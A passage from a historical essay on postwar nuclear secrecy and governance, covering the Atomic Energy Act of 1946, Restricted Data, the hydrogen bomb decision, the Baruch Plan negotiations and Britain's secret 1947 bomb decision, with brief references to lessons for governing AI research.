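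Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, usually called the Smyth Report, was frank about how the program began. It disclosed that the Army and Navy put up the first $6,000 in February 1940, and how few people had belonged to the Top Policy Group. In his last chapter, Smyth admitted that neither Congress nor the people had been able to debate the bomb, and wrote that in a free country "decisions must be made by the people through their representatives". He also wrote that the scientists had debated these questions vigorously and that their conclusions had gone to the highest authorities, but he did not mention that Stimson's office had filed Szilard's petition away unanswered.

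In a foreword to Smyth's book, Groves told readers that it contained all the scientific information he could release, and warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked prosecution under the Espionage Act. The book therefore also set a limit on what scientists and journalists could safely publish. Smyth could say a good deal about physics, much of which foreign scientists knew or could work out, but far less about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had taken most of the money. This probably encouraged the idea that the bomb depended on a secret formula. Time's *All Over Again* reported in 1946 that senators working on atomic legislation agreed on keeping "the secret", though scientists insisted there was none. The senators disagreed about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

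### The War Department's bill and the campaign against it

The War Department had drafted a bill on atomic energy before most members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) traces the bill to Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, two War Department lawyers who worked with the Interim Committee in July 1945 and drew on an earlier draft by Bush and Conant. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in early October, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

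The May-Johnson bill would have put all fissionable material, plants, patents and technical information under a commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. It would have let the President appoint military officers to both posts in some circumstances, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard from Groves, Bush and Conant, who all supported the bill. Gosling adds that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, with some misgivings.

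Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the bill. Now that the bomb was public, they could appeal to newspapers and members of Congress instead of going through the Army. Szilard, Urey and Condon protested at the single day of hearings, and Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary, and won the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation. According to the Nuclear Museum, the law professor Edward Levi helped the Chicago group with its case against the bill.

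May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard brought a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations, which argued that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review". The commission could use its own security rules to hide the policies people wanted to criticise. This was a better argument than the complaint about soldiers, because it would also have applied to a commission of civilians.

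The scientists had help inside the government. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and John Snyder, a senior adviser to Truman, sent him a list of its faults. Truman withdrew his support. A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut then spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics, with Condon as its adviser. It is hard to say what would have happened without Vandenberg, but if the scientists had stayed quiet, May would probably have had his one-day hearing and a quick vote.

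### What survived of the McMahon bill

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December 1945. He proposed a civilian commission and tried to leave basic science free while restricting "related technical information". The civilian commission survived, though the Senate added a committee to represent the armed services. The House voted to put one military member on the commission itself, but Time reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, made the House back down. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

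Congress dropped the distinction between science and technology, and Quist gives two reasons. First, witnesses told the senators that nobody could separate the two, and one said that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Second, news broke in early 1946 of Soviet atomic espionage in Canada and the United States, and members who already thought the Espionage Act too weak wanted tighter controls.

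| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A commission with a powerful administrator and deputy | Five full-time commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms |
| Military role | Officers could hold the two top posts | A liaison committee that can appeal through the service secretaries to the President; an officer heads the weapons division |
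| Penalties for disclosure | A fine of up to $100,000 and ten years in prison (Gosling) or five (National WWII Museum) | Up to ten years if the person had reason to expect harm to the United States or advantage to a foreign nation; up to twenty, life or death in cases of intent |
| Outside oversight | Very little, according to the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists | A joint committee of Congress, with a right to full information |

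The scientists lost on secrecy. They had objected to May-Johnson partly because of its penalties, but the law that passed instead allowed the death penalty. The harshest penalties applied only to people who meant to injure the United States, and only if a jury recommended them, so a physicist who was merely indiscreet had less to fear than the maximum suggests.

### The commission and the joint committee

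The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it owned all fissionable material in the country and almost all the plants that could make it. It could produce bombs only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilian scientists and engineers advised it.

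Congress gave oversight to a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of either group from one party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". It could subpoena witnesses and documents and hire its own experts, and every bill on atomic energy went to it. The seven leaders whom Stimson briefed in 1944 had none of these powers. Albert Engel could have demanded an answer about Oak Ridge if he had sat on such a committee.

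Congress also left some wartime habits in place. The act let it appropriate money that the commission would account for only by its own certificate, which gave something like the black budget a legal basis. Congress did not settle who could order an atomic attack, and the statute had no equivalent of Marshall's rule about a third bomb. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the law covers who makes and holds the weapons but sets no formal rules for their use.

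### How information can be secret from birth

Congress's most unusual invention was Restricted Data. It defined this as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power, except what the commission decided could safely be published. To see how odd this is, compare it with ordinary classification, which rests on an order from the President:

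1. Someone in the government produces or receives a piece of information.
2. An official with the authority to classify judges that it meets the order's definition of a national security secret.
3. The information becomes classified because of that judgment. If nobody makes it, the information stays unclassified.

With Restricted Data the order is reversed:

1. Congress defines the subject in advance.
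2. Someone produces information on that subject, perhaps a private citizen with no government contract.
3. The information is secret at once, before any official has seen it, and its author may not pass it to anyone without clearance.
4. It stays secret until officials decide to release it.

So nuclear information, unlike ordinary information, stays closed unless officials act to open it. Quist notes that a person could in theory create Restricted Data and then be forbidden to possess it. In practice someone still has to decide what fits the definition, and under rules issued in 1998 only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can apply it to private work. A secretary first did so in 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. Congress had loosened the test for releasing Restricted Data in 1954, from no adverse effect on security to no "undue risk".

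The government has taken only one uncooperative private party to court over Restricted Data. In 1979 it won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case when others published much the same information, so the higher courts never ruled on whether Congress could make a citizen's own ideas secret. The same question now arises for dangerous AI research, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the atomic law as a precedent for classifying it. Mark and Scher expect courts would presume a ban on publishing such research unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

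### The hydrogen bomb: who was asked this time

The new institutions faced their hardest challenge after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use a fission bomb to set off fusion in isotopes of hydrogen, and its power had no obvious upper limit. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for an all-out effort to build the Super, according to Time's *A Matter of Energy*. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, asked for advice from the General Advisory Committee, which met under Oppenheimer at the end of the month.

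In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even, but the eight members present unanimously advised against an all-out effort. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit itself never to build the bomb, which they feared might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

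There were practical objections too. Nobody had a working design for the Super, and it seemed to need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium. Gordon Dean, another commissioner, later testified that the country might have given up 20 to 80 plutonium bombs to build one Super, which might then have failed after two or three years of work.

Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant had all supported using the atomic bomb on Japan. Officials had asked them in 1945 how to use a weapon that was nearly finished. In 1949 they could advise against building the hydrogen bomb before the country had committed itself. The Atomic Energy Commission sent their advice to the President in November with a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, which described a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The commissioners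 said they could not finally resolve the question themselves, though three of the five, including Lilienthal and Henry Smyth, opposed going ahead.

The advisers had also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement of policy. The public instead learned of the weapon from Senator Johnson, the sponsor of the defeated 1945 bill and now a member of the Joint Committee, during a television debate about atomic secrecy on 1 November. While arguing that scientists wanted to give too much away, he revealed that they were trying to make a "superbomb" a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The *Washington Post* picked up the story on 18 November. In Pozen's terms, a deep secret had become a shallow one.

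Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not wait for their advice. McMahon, who had fought for civilian control, now pressed Truman to build the bomb. A Joint Committee print records that McMahon's staff studied the weapon in relation to international control. In *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, Hewlett and Duncan describe a "military-Congressional alliance" behind the Super.

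The three advisers took their recommendation to the White House on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal had signed it but still explained his doubts to Truman. According to Lilienthal's journal, the meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman said that there had been so much excitement since Senator Johnson's remarks that he had little choice but to go ahead. That day Truman announced that he had directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The word "continue" understated the decision, which most of his commissioners and all the scientific advisers at the October meeting had opposed.

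### Civilian oversight, or a larger closed circle?

The decision to build the hydrogen bomb was clearly better made than the decision to use the atomic bomb. The President heard from people who opposed it, and he decided before the weapon existed. Elected legislators knew what he was considering and could press him. Most of those who did so wanted the bomb, but that does not weaken their right to be involved. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's former deputy, unintentionally supported this view in a 1950 conversation that Quist quotes from Nichols's memoirs. Asked about running missile development like the Manhattan Project, Nichols said it was impossible in peacetime to get the secrecy needed "to avoid interference".

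But the interference came from a small group with clearances. Congress as a whole never voted on whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and most members depended on what eighteen colleagues were free to tell them. The commission could also be timid. Hewlett and Duncan record that Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, complained to Lilienthal in 1948 that the commission avoided anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". Foreign governments had no part in the hydrogen bomb decision, although talks on atomic energy had been under way at the United Nations since 1946.

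Voters had about ten weeks between the newspaper story and Truman's announcement to argue about the Super. They did not know that the government's scientific advisers opposed it, how many other weapons the country might have to give up to build it, or that nobody knew how to make it work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in 1951. The people who could have told voters these things risked prosecution. The new institutions therefore improved deliberation within the government a good deal but did rather little for public debate.

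Experts still could not speak freely after Truman's announcement. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Four years later the government published the transcript of Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing, and the public could learn much about the 1949 dispute from it. *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* (Wellerstein, 2015) reports that the censor had removed Dean's estimate of how many plutonium bombs the United States would forgo to build hydrogen bombs, probably because a foreign scientist could have used it to work out how much plutonium or tritium the weapons needed.

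## What did the Baruch Plan offer, and why was it not accepted?

In June 1946, while Congress was still debating who should control atomic energy at home, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. In return, other countries would have to let an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, admit its inspectors and accept punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Neither government gave way. OSTI's *international control*, a page of the US Energy Department's history of the Manhattan Project, describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947".

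### From Washington to Moscow to the United Nations

Truman told Congress on 3 October 1945 that he would seek international control. On 15 November he signed a declaration in Washington with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. They offered to share basic science with any nation that would do the same. They would hold back practical know-how until the world had "effective enforceable safeguards" against its military use, because the methods for making reactor fuel and bomb material were largely the same. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission that would work "by separate stages", completing each one before starting the next. These details come from *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for a House subcommittee.

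In December Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow. He had told Szilard in May that the bomb would make the Russians more manageable, but he changed his approach when he found the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. This account comes from *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written to find lessons for technologies such as AI.

At Moscow, each side won a clause it cared about. The United States got the separate stages, which would protect its secrets until controls were working. In exchange, the Soviet Union got a commission that answered on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. The later talks stalled over the stages and the veto.

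The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members represented the Security Council countries and Canada. The commission was to propose ways to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful purposes, eliminate atomic weapons "from national armaments" and protect countries that complied against others that cheated.

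### An authority that would own the dangerous parts

The American government now needed a plan to put before the Commission. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, with Bush, Conant, Groves and McCloy as members. The committee recruited a board of five consultants to do most of the work. Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the board, which also included Oppenheimer and three company executives. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics and took the lead in drafting. The State Department published the result in late March as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

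The consultants began with the obvious scheme, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept their word. They rejected it for several reasons:

- A country making reactor fuel and a country making a bomb do mostly the same things, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners of a plant intended.
- The work would take an enormous staff. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, a type of factory for separating uranium, according to Barnard (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.
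- Good scientists would not want jobs that consisted only of policing other people's work, and an inspector who did no research would soon fall behind the people trying to deceive him.
- Countries would still be rivals in a field where each had reason to suspect the others, and suspicion would tempt them to start secret programs of their own.

So the consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. A new Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, the only known raw materials for atomic energy, and run the mines. Only the Authority would refine the ores, separate uranium-235, operate reactors that made plutonium and study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do "safe" work under licence, such as running small research reactors and some power stations.

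The plan would make violations much easier to recognise. A government that opened its own uranium mine or separation plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose, so the Authority's staff would not have to prove that the government intended to build a bomb. Because the staff would also be running plants and doing research, they would probably understand what they saw.

The Authority would have had no army to stop a country from seizing an international plant on its own soil. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would have a decisive advantage if the system broke down. A seizure would clearly warn other countries, which could then take over the plants on their own territory and arm themselves. Baruch later told the Commission that a country that seized a plant might need twelve months to make a bomb, or less if it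 had prepared in secret. The scheme was meant to prevent a surprise atomic attack, but it could not guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb.

The weakest part of the proposal was the line between safe and dangerous work. It relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another isotope so that it would still produce power but would be useless in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a skilled and determined country could reverse the process. Groves and some scientists criticised the idea as soon as the State Department published it, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it has never worked as hoped. Without denaturing, many power reactors would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to take over a much larger industry. The consultants may also have underestimated how hard it would be to control the ores, since prospectors later found uranium where nobody in 1946 had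 expected it.

Wartime secrecy also made the proposal harder for foreigners to judge. The consultants wanted to keep thorium out of national reactors, but they could not explain why. As Wu points out, it was still secret that thorium in a reactor turns into uranium-233, which can undergo fission.

### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he had stated in writing that the government would disclose nothing without safeguards and make no agreement without Congress's consent. Baruch surrounded himself with bankers and a mining engineer, and refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined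 to continue under him, partly so that they could criticise him if they disagreed.

Baruch addressed the Commission's first meeting on 14 June. He kept the international authority but made several changes, which appear in the text of his speech, Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946):

- **Punishment.** Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out, according to Gosling.
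- **The veto.** No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the agreement.
- **Mines.** The Authority would have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, but it would not necessarily own and run the mines. Mining companies had lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and one of his advisers thought it violated the rights of private enterprise.
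- **Inspection.** Baruch thought the public had overestimated denaturing. He relied more on licences and inspection, and wanted the Authority's representatives to be free to enter and leave every country.

Baruch, who warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," had a serious argument against letting countries veto punishment. The Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union or the United States could break the treaty and then block any penalty.

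Critics including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann replied that the veto hardly mattered. They argued that if a great power started building bombs in defiance of the treaty, the system would already have collapsed. A veto at the United Nations would not stop the other countries from responding as they saw fit, even by going to war, and removing it would not make them fight if they were unwilling. The critics were right about this. Baruch had staked much of his plan on removing the veto, which would have made little practical difference, and he could not easily drop the demand after telling the American public how vital it was.

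The veto mattered politically to the Soviet Union because it expected to be outvoted. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that an international authority would probably be American in practice. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could face an attack that the United Nations had declared lawful.

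### Who would have to move first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a proposal that put the steps in nearly the opposite order.

| Question | American plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | A treaty creating the Authority and fixing punishments | A treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons |
| When does the United States share its secrets? | Some theory during the talks, and the rest in stages as the Authority begins each kind of work | A committee would make recommendations on exchanging scientific information |
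| When do inspectors enter? | Early, because the Authority must first find and control the world's uranium and thorium | After the ban, under arrangements that a second committee would work out |
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | The Authority, which takes them over in stages | National governments |
| When does the United States disarm? | After the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
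| Who punishes violators? | The United Nations, without a veto | Each country under its own laws, with the Security Council's veto intact |

The consultants had not wanted to write a timetable, because they thought it bad tactics to build distrust of the Soviet Union into the plan. They preferred to work out the stages in negotiation. But Conant, Bush and Groves insisted on a timetable. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Groves wanted the stages to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

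The consultants gave in and added a section on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They sorted American secrets by when other countries would need them. The UN Commission would receive enough theory to understand the proposals. The Authority would receive practical knowledge for each job when it was ready to begin that job, starting with mining, and could learn about bomb design much later. The consultants thought disclosing the theory might shorten a rival's program by a year or so, or make no real difference. They wrote that if the effort collapsed along the way, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

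Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but he was vague about the date. According to Wu's summary, this would happen once the Authority was established. But in the speech, Baruch said it would happen when the system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place, which could have been years later. He did not say who would decide that the system was effective.

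Henry Wallace, who had sat in the Top Policy Group as Vice President and was now Secretary of Commerce, explained the problem from the Soviet side. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its progress in atomic research and American ignorance of how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the plan while losing little.

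They attribute this order of steps to Baruch, but the consultants had already written that controlling raw materials was "the first job that the Authority must undertake". The consultants' reason was technical, since nobody can keep track of uranium without knowing where it is. The fault Wallace found was therefore also in the more generous plan.

Gromyko's proposal had the same fault in reverse. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, and only later learned whether the Soviet Union would accept serious inspection. Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible risk. A fairer timetable might have paired those risks, for instance by having the United States stop making bombs while inspectors surveyed Soviet uranium. Baruch offered nothing like this, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should be free to make bombs for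 most of the process.

### Six months of talks

In July Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that inspection violated national sovereignty. Baruch later replied that every treaty limits a country's sovereignty and that governments accept such limits because they gain from them.

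The delegates then asked a committee of scientists whether control was technically possible. The scientists set politics aside and reported in the autumn that they could find no scientific reason to think it impossible. American secrecy limited the evidence for even this modest conclusion. Most of the committee's information came from Smyth's book and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and the Soviet representative would accept its findings only as "hypothetical and conditional" because the information was "limited and incomplete".

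Meanwhile, both countries kept working on bombs. The Soviet Union was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, and on 25 July it exploded another underwater. Zaidi and Dafoe connect the tests with rivalry between the American armed services, so they may not have been meant as a message to Moscow. But the United States was publicly displaying a weapon it had just offered to renounce. The American stockpile was small, with about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948.

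The Soviet position softened somewhat in the autumn. David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to describe this change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Skobeltsyn warned the Soviet leadership that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any form of verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was in New York, suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals. Stalin agreed two days later.

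This was a substantive change, but it did not bring the two sides close to an agreement. Molotov wanted the inspection bodies to operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When Soviet delegates gave more details the following year, they offered periodic inspections of declared plants, opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country and said almost nothing about how to find secret plants. American officials thought this amounted to little more than auditing records.

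Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. In the last days of December the Commission approved a report based largely on his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Holloway and Wu both make clear that it took place in the Commission.) The Commission then sent its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the plan, so the ten votes could not put it into effect. Baruch and his staff resigned.

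The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The delegates produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which they admitted they had reached an impasse. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but had no power to enforce it. By the time the Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

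### Did either government want an agreement?

Some historians think the American offer was never serious, and one has suggested that Baruch designed it as propaganda. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his advisers thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the American lead to last for decades. Truman was interested in international control early in 1946 but lost interest by the middle of the year, around the time of Baruch's speech, as he became convinced that concessions would not change Soviet foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American government negotiated only for propaganda from then on.

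Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and their colleagues nonetheless sincerely believed that their plan could work, and Acheson's committee called it a hopeful approach. But they had no part in the negotiations. The negotiators may have been willing to carry out the plan if the Soviet Union accepted it unchanged, while having little reason to improve it. The offer would then have been one-sided but not fraudulent.

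There is stronger evidence that the Soviet Union would have refused almost any plan. In August 1945, four months before the Moscow meeting, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch's plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb, and thought Stalin had also expected Truman to keep the American ones. Gromyko was recalling events from decades earlier, but his account fits the wartime date of Stalin's order and the records of 1946.

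The Soviet Union also had reasons to fear inspection that were unrelated to wanting a bomb. The war had devastated the country, and its rulers did not want the United States to learn how weak it was. Inspectors could also have identified targets for an attack. This fear had some basis. American generals including Carl Spaatz, who had received the order to bomb Japan, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting atomic weapons. In January 1946 American planners drew up a war plan that named 17 Soviet cities as targets.

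Zaidi and Dafoe treat inspection as a basic obstacle to agreement. Inspection thorough enough to convince Washington that no secret program existed would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and inspection that Moscow could tolerate would not have convinced Washington. Better diplomacy might have reduced the problem but could hardly have removed it while the two governments feared each other so much.

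Secrecy and spying made the distrust worse. Franck and his colleagues had warned that after a surprise attack with a secret weapon, other countries would doubt American promises to control it. In February 1946, reports of spying reduced support for international control among officials and the public, and strengthened the belief that there was a single atomic secret to protect. Yet in a poll the previous September, about 90 percent of Americans had said the country could not keep it for long. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy, and Stalin had decided to build a bomb before any of it became public.

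American officials also made poor decisions because they kept so much from one another. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Conant called this "highly unsafe", but few could challenge Groves because he had access to more secrets. He was confident partly because of an effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss. The officers who wrote the January war plan assumed that they would have 196 bombs, and even Truman did not know how few bombs the country had until Lilienthal told him in 1947. Officials who expected a twenty-year monopoly had less reason to compromise than those who expected it to last three or four years.

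The same secrecy had delayed serious work on international control. Bohr, Bush and Conant had raised the subject in 1944, but the government did not have a detailed plan until seven months after Hiroshima. By then the wartime alliance was breaking down.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many causes that removing one would probably not have changed the result. They doubt that clearer thinking or more skilful diplomacy would have been enough. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, a Soviet Union willing to accept second place, or two powers of roughly equal strength that could trade equivalent concessions.

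This seems right for the full scheme of 1946, but the causes were not equally important. Either Stalin's determination or the conflict over inspection would probably have been enough to defeat the plan. Muddle and bad personal relations made the American offer worse but did not decide the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they are drawing lessons from a single case and that historians have done much less work on the Soviet Union than on the United States. Their conclusion also does not show that an approach to the Soviet Union would have failed in 1944, before either country had a bomb to give up.

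Stalin's refusal to accept any plan helps explain why the talks failed. But American officials did not know in 1946 that he would refuse, so they were still obliged to make an offer that another government could reasonably accept.

### Could an offer made after Hiroshima seek consent?

The United States had already built and used the bomb without giving any country except Britain a say in either decision. Baruch's plan could not change that, so the remaining question is whether it gave the excluded countries a real say in what happened next.

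The best case for the Baruch Plan is that the United States sought international agreement as soon as it could. It could not have asked the world's permission to develop a secret weapon while it was fighting Germany and Japan, but within four months of Hiroshima it had proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. It then offered to give up a monopoly that no other country could have taken from it by force. Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the plan as a guarantee to eliminate the entire American stockpile once the proposed international Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. The United States would also have had to hand over Oak Ridge and Hanford, admit inspectors and give up its veto over punishment for violations.

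The process was far more open than anything that preceded the bombing of Japan. The State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for public discussion, and Baruch gave his speech in public. Congress had a say through its power to approve a treaty. Ten of the Commission's twelve members supported the resulting plan, and the Soviet Union was able to refuse. Making disarmament the last step does not prove bad faith, because a government can honestly ask others to accept a system while refusing to disarm until it knows the system works.

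There are good answers to much of this. Many of the governments that voted for the plan were American allies, so their support is weak evidence that it was fair to the Soviet Union. Baruch called his plan a basis for discussion, but Wu notes that it came to be regarded as a rather firm statement of the American position. Refusing also carried its own penalty, because any country that refused would continue to face a rival with atomic bombs.

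The strongest objection to treating the plan as a request for consent is that the American program did not depend on the answer. Asking for consent normally means being prepared to act differently if the other party refuses. The United States kept making bombs during the talks, tested two of them, and continued after the talks failed. Other countries could accept or reject the international authority, but they had no way to refuse consent to the American arsenal.

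The offer could count as seeking consent to a new system of control, though not to the bomb itself. The consultants' version fit that description better than Baruch's. A pause in tests and production during the talks would have made the offer more convincing, but it might still have failed to move Stalin. American planners would have considered a pause a real sacrifice, because they had only about seven bombs and the army was shrinking rapidly.

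## Did other countries decide on the bomb more openly?

Leaders in Britain, France, Israel and South Africa made the main decisions about the bomb in small groups, as American leaders had. The world war might explain the secrecy of the American program, but the other four countries were not fighting a world war when they decided to build the bomb. Sweden and Switzerland debated the bomb in public, and neither built one.

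### Britain: the decision of January 1947

Clement Attlee's Labour government took power in July 1945, when Britain was nearly bankrupt. Attlee handled atomic matters through a committee of ministers called GEN 75. In December 1945 the committee approved a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. Ministers had approved a source of bomb material a year before they formally agreed to make a bomb.

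Ministers argued seriously about cost. On 25 October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade, told GEN 75 that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a plant to separate uranium-235. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, wanted a British bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he prevailed. The official minutes omit Bevin's remark. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* traces it to Michael Perrin, an adviser at the meeting, who repeated it on television in 1982.

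Attlee took the decision about the bomb itself to a new committee, GEN 163, which met once, on 8 January 1947. He and five other ministers authorised research and development under special secrecy, without consulting the full Cabinet. The spending ministers, Dalton and Cripps, were absent, which *What's the Context?* (2022), a post on the British government's history blog, calls "no coincidence". Fear of leaks cannot explain leaving them out, because both men had discussed atomic plants in GEN 75 less than three months earlier.

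The ministers had reasonable grounds for wanting a bomb. Congress had cut Britain off from American atomic information in August 1946, NATO was more than two years away, and Attlee feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe. *What’s the Context?* goes further and calls such decisions "impossible not to take". Attlee had not invited two senior ministers who might have disputed that.

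### What Parliament heard, and what it paid

Sixteen months later the government arranged for a Labour backbencher, George Jeger, to ask about progress on modern weapons. A. V. Alexander, the Minister of Defence and one of the six ministers at the January meeting, replied that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed". When Jeger asked for more, Alexander said that giving further information would not be in the public interest. The whole exchange, on 12 May 1948, fills a few lines of Hansard (1948), the official record of debates.

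This turned a deep secret into a shallow one more than four years before the first British test. Britain held two general elections in that time, and voters could have made the bomb an issue, which Americans could not do before Hiroshima. But the opposition also wanted a bomb. Its leader, Churchill, had told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody had challenged him.

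Members who wanted to examine the program got little help. In April 1948 Raymond Blackburn asked ministers to reconsider the Select Committee on Estimates' proposal for an impartial House committee on atomic energy (Hansard 1948). The American Congress already had such a committee. When Emrys Hughes, a Labour critic of the bomb, asked about its cost in July 1949, Alexander sent him a copy of the 1948 answer and said he had nothing to add to it (Hansard 1949).

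Churchill returned to office in October 1951, and in December officials explained to him how Attlee's governments had hidden spending on the bomb. The Minister of Supply later told the House that the money had gone through his ministry's general budget (Hansard (1952)), much as American leaders had used a broad Army heading in 1944. On 23 October 1952, three weeks after the first British test, Churchill said he had been "rather astonished" that well over £100 million had been spent without Parliament's knowledge. In the same answer, he said he would follow his predecessors' precedent on accounts (Hansard (1952)). Churchill had kept his own War Cabinet ignorant of the bomb, so he was probably astonished more by the skill of the concealment than by the principle.

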